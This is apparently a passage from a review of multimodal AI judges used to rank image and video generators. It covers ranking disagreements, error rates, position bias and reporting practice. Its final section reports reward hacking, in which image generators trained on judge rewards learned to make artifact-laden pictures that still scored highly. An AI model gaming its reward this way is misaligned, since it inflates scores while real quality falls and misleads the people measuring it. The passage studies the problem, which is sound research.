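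This is a large disagreement about which model is best, but its cause is harder to identify. *GenArena* attributes the improvement to the change of format, but the judge changed too. The single scores also came from three earlier papers and, for FLUX.2 dev, the researchers' own run. The score that kept Nano Banana out of first place came from a different paper than the scores of the top two models. Differences in settings or judge version could account for some of the disagreement, especially as the top four scores were all between 7.10 and 7.56.

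Noise is a less likely explanation. When Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its judgments five times on these prompts, its self-agreement was 0.52 for single scores and 0.66 for comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is poor for individual verdicts, but averaging over the whole prompt set should remove most of the noise.

LMArena is also an imperfect standard, because its voters write their own prompts. *GenArena*'s ranking on pictures that combine several references correlates at only 0.50 with LMArena's, which the paper attributes to LMArena's simpler prompts. The difference in prompts could also explain part of GPT-4.1's disagreement with LMArena, but not why another judge did much better on identical prompts.

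Low agreement with people on single pairs does not necessarily mean that a judge ranks models wrongly. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson compared judges' ratings with human ratings of pictures from 14 open generators. The kappa for overall preference was 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raters used a five-point scale, so kappa counted it as a disagreement when a judge chose "slightly better" and a person chose "much better". The correlations, which give partial credit for close ratings, were higher, at 0.46 and 0.41.

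Even a judge that is wrong 40% of the time will rank two generators correctly, given enough comparisons, if its errors favour neither. Suppose one generator truly wins 60% of comparisons. The judge will pick it in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of them. Distinguishing 52% from an even split takes about 2,500 comparisons, whereas a perfect judge would pick it 60% of the time, which takes only about 100 to distinguish.

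The study also found a difference between human and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ratings that could favour particular generators. In human ratings, overall preference correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings, overall preference correlated highly with the presence of those objects. A judge with those priorities would overrate a generator that follows prompts but makes ugly pictures. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not rank the generators by the judges' preferences, so it is unknown whether the order would have changed.

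Researchers have documented few ranking reversals on real multimodal leaderboards, partly because they have seldom collected human and model verdicts on the same outputs for enough systems. The evidence is consistent with judges that usually identify large differences but are unreliable about small ones. It does not support the claim that the typical leaderboard's ranking is reversed.

### Reporting a judged result

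A benchmark that uses several judges should publish each judge's ranking, because differences between the rankings show which positions are uncertain. *CLIP-CC-Bench* (2026), which ranks 17 models by their descriptions of videos, averages five judges' ranks rather than their scores, so a judge with an unusually wide spread of scores doesn't dominate. Averaging ranks doesn't remove a preference that the judges share, and adding judges doesn't always improve accuracy. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, a combination of three judges did no better than Gemini alone.

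*CLIP-CC-Bench* also recalculates its ranking on 1,000 random resamples of the videos. The leading model came first every time, and nearly all the others stayed within one place of their reported position. This is good practice, but it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of videos. A bias in the judge would affect every resample, so a wrong ranking would look just as stable.

Repeating the same judgment also helps little. When Hu and colleagues took majority votes over nine runs, GPT and Gemini judges improved by about one percentage point and Qwen3-VL did not improve. This suggests that noise is not the main problem, because voting should have helped more if it were.

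Pairwise comparisons should be run in both orders, and the report should state how it counts conflicting verdicts. *GenArena* counts them as ties but does not let the judge declare a tie. It adopted this rule after finding that Qwen3-VL-8B called a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner. Forcing a choice raised accuracy across all the clear-winner pairs from 54.9% to 83.9%. Random guesses on the former ties would have raised it only to about 74%, so the judge's forced choices were better than chance. By contrast, the judges in *Whose Values Are Generated?* hardly ever used the tie option, so a rule that suits one judge may not suit another.

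Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found that discarding verdicts that depend on order helped with one judge but not another. The judges chose the best of several generated pictures for each of 300 prompts. Reordering the pictures changed the choice of a judge with four billion parameters for 60% of the prompts, and the choices that stayed the same were much better than random. When the same filter was applied to a judge with eight billion parameters and almost no position bias, most of the choices it discarded were good.

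The human-labelled sample should include outputs from every system in the ranking, and the judge's error rates should be estimated separately for each. Pooling the outputs would hide differences in error between systems, which can reverse their order. Fiedler recommends publishing q₀ and q₁ for each system with confidence intervals, and saying whether the scores are raw or corrected. Estimating either rate to within five percentage points can take almost 400 labels. Few benchmark developers will pay for that many on every system, but a smaller sample for the top two or three would still be enough to detect a large bias.

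The report should also include the judge's exact version and prompt. Scores from two versions should not appear in the same table unless someone has rescored the older outputs, as the mixed sources of the GPT-4.1 ranking illustrate. The prompt matters because it can contain cues about the right answer. Huang and colleagues told five judges that most evaluators preferred one of two edits, but this majority was invented. For all five judges, agreement with people fell when the invented majority favored the edit people had rejected and rose when it favored the edit they had chosen. A validation study that leaked the right answer in this way would make any judge look better than it is.

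### Biased judges as rewards

When a judge's verdicts serve as a training reward, the model being trained can pick up the judge's bias. Khan and colleagues warn that a judge that fails to penalise errors may reinforce those errors in training, though their experiments did not include any training.

Selecting the best of several outputs is the mildest form of this. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an output's quality and some irrelevant feature, such as length, and that the two vary independently and by equal amounts. If the judge picks the best of eight outputs, average quality rises by about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 1.4 for a perfect judge. The irrelevant feature rises by about the same amount as quality, so selection with a biased judge can improve the outputs and exaggerate the bias at the same time.

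Hu and colleagues had seven judges choose among eight outputs and found that judges with higher accuracy on their benchmark produced larger gains, with correlations above 0.8 in every setting. Using GPT-5 as the selector raised GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, from 32% to 45%. They did not report whether the chosen answers also contained more images, a feature GPT-5 overrates.

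Training can go further than selection, because the model can learn to produce new kinds of output on which nobody has tested the judge. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the result, known as *reward hacking*, as reward scores rising while people find the pictures worse. Stopping training early limits the damage but does not fix the reward.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained image generators on several kinds of reward, some for attractiveness or human preference and others for matching the prompt. In every setting, the generators learned to make pictures that had unrealistic artifacts but still received high scores. Adding a second reward that penalises artifacts reduced the problem. One would expect this from judges that are lenient about visual defects, because they don't penalise a generator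 for producing them.

The damage depends on what the reward fails to measure. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on the preference model PickScore tends to lower image quality, and that training on a reward for legible text slightly worsens how the pictures look. In the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, PickScore also agreed with people on only 58.6% of picture pairs, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5. The benchmark leaves out easy pairs, so both would do better on ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that older preference models were trained on pictures from earlier generators and have trouble with better ones. If so, a reward that worked at the start of training may become less reliable as the generator improves.

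Much of this evidence concerns specialised scoring models like PickScore and may not transfer to general multimodal judges that write out their reasoning. *MJ-Bench* (2024) tested judges more directly by fine-tuning six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on feedback from a different judge, and having people compare the pictures. Repeating this with current judges, and counting how often features they are known to overrate appear in the pictures before and after training, would show how much of a judge's bias the trained model inherits.
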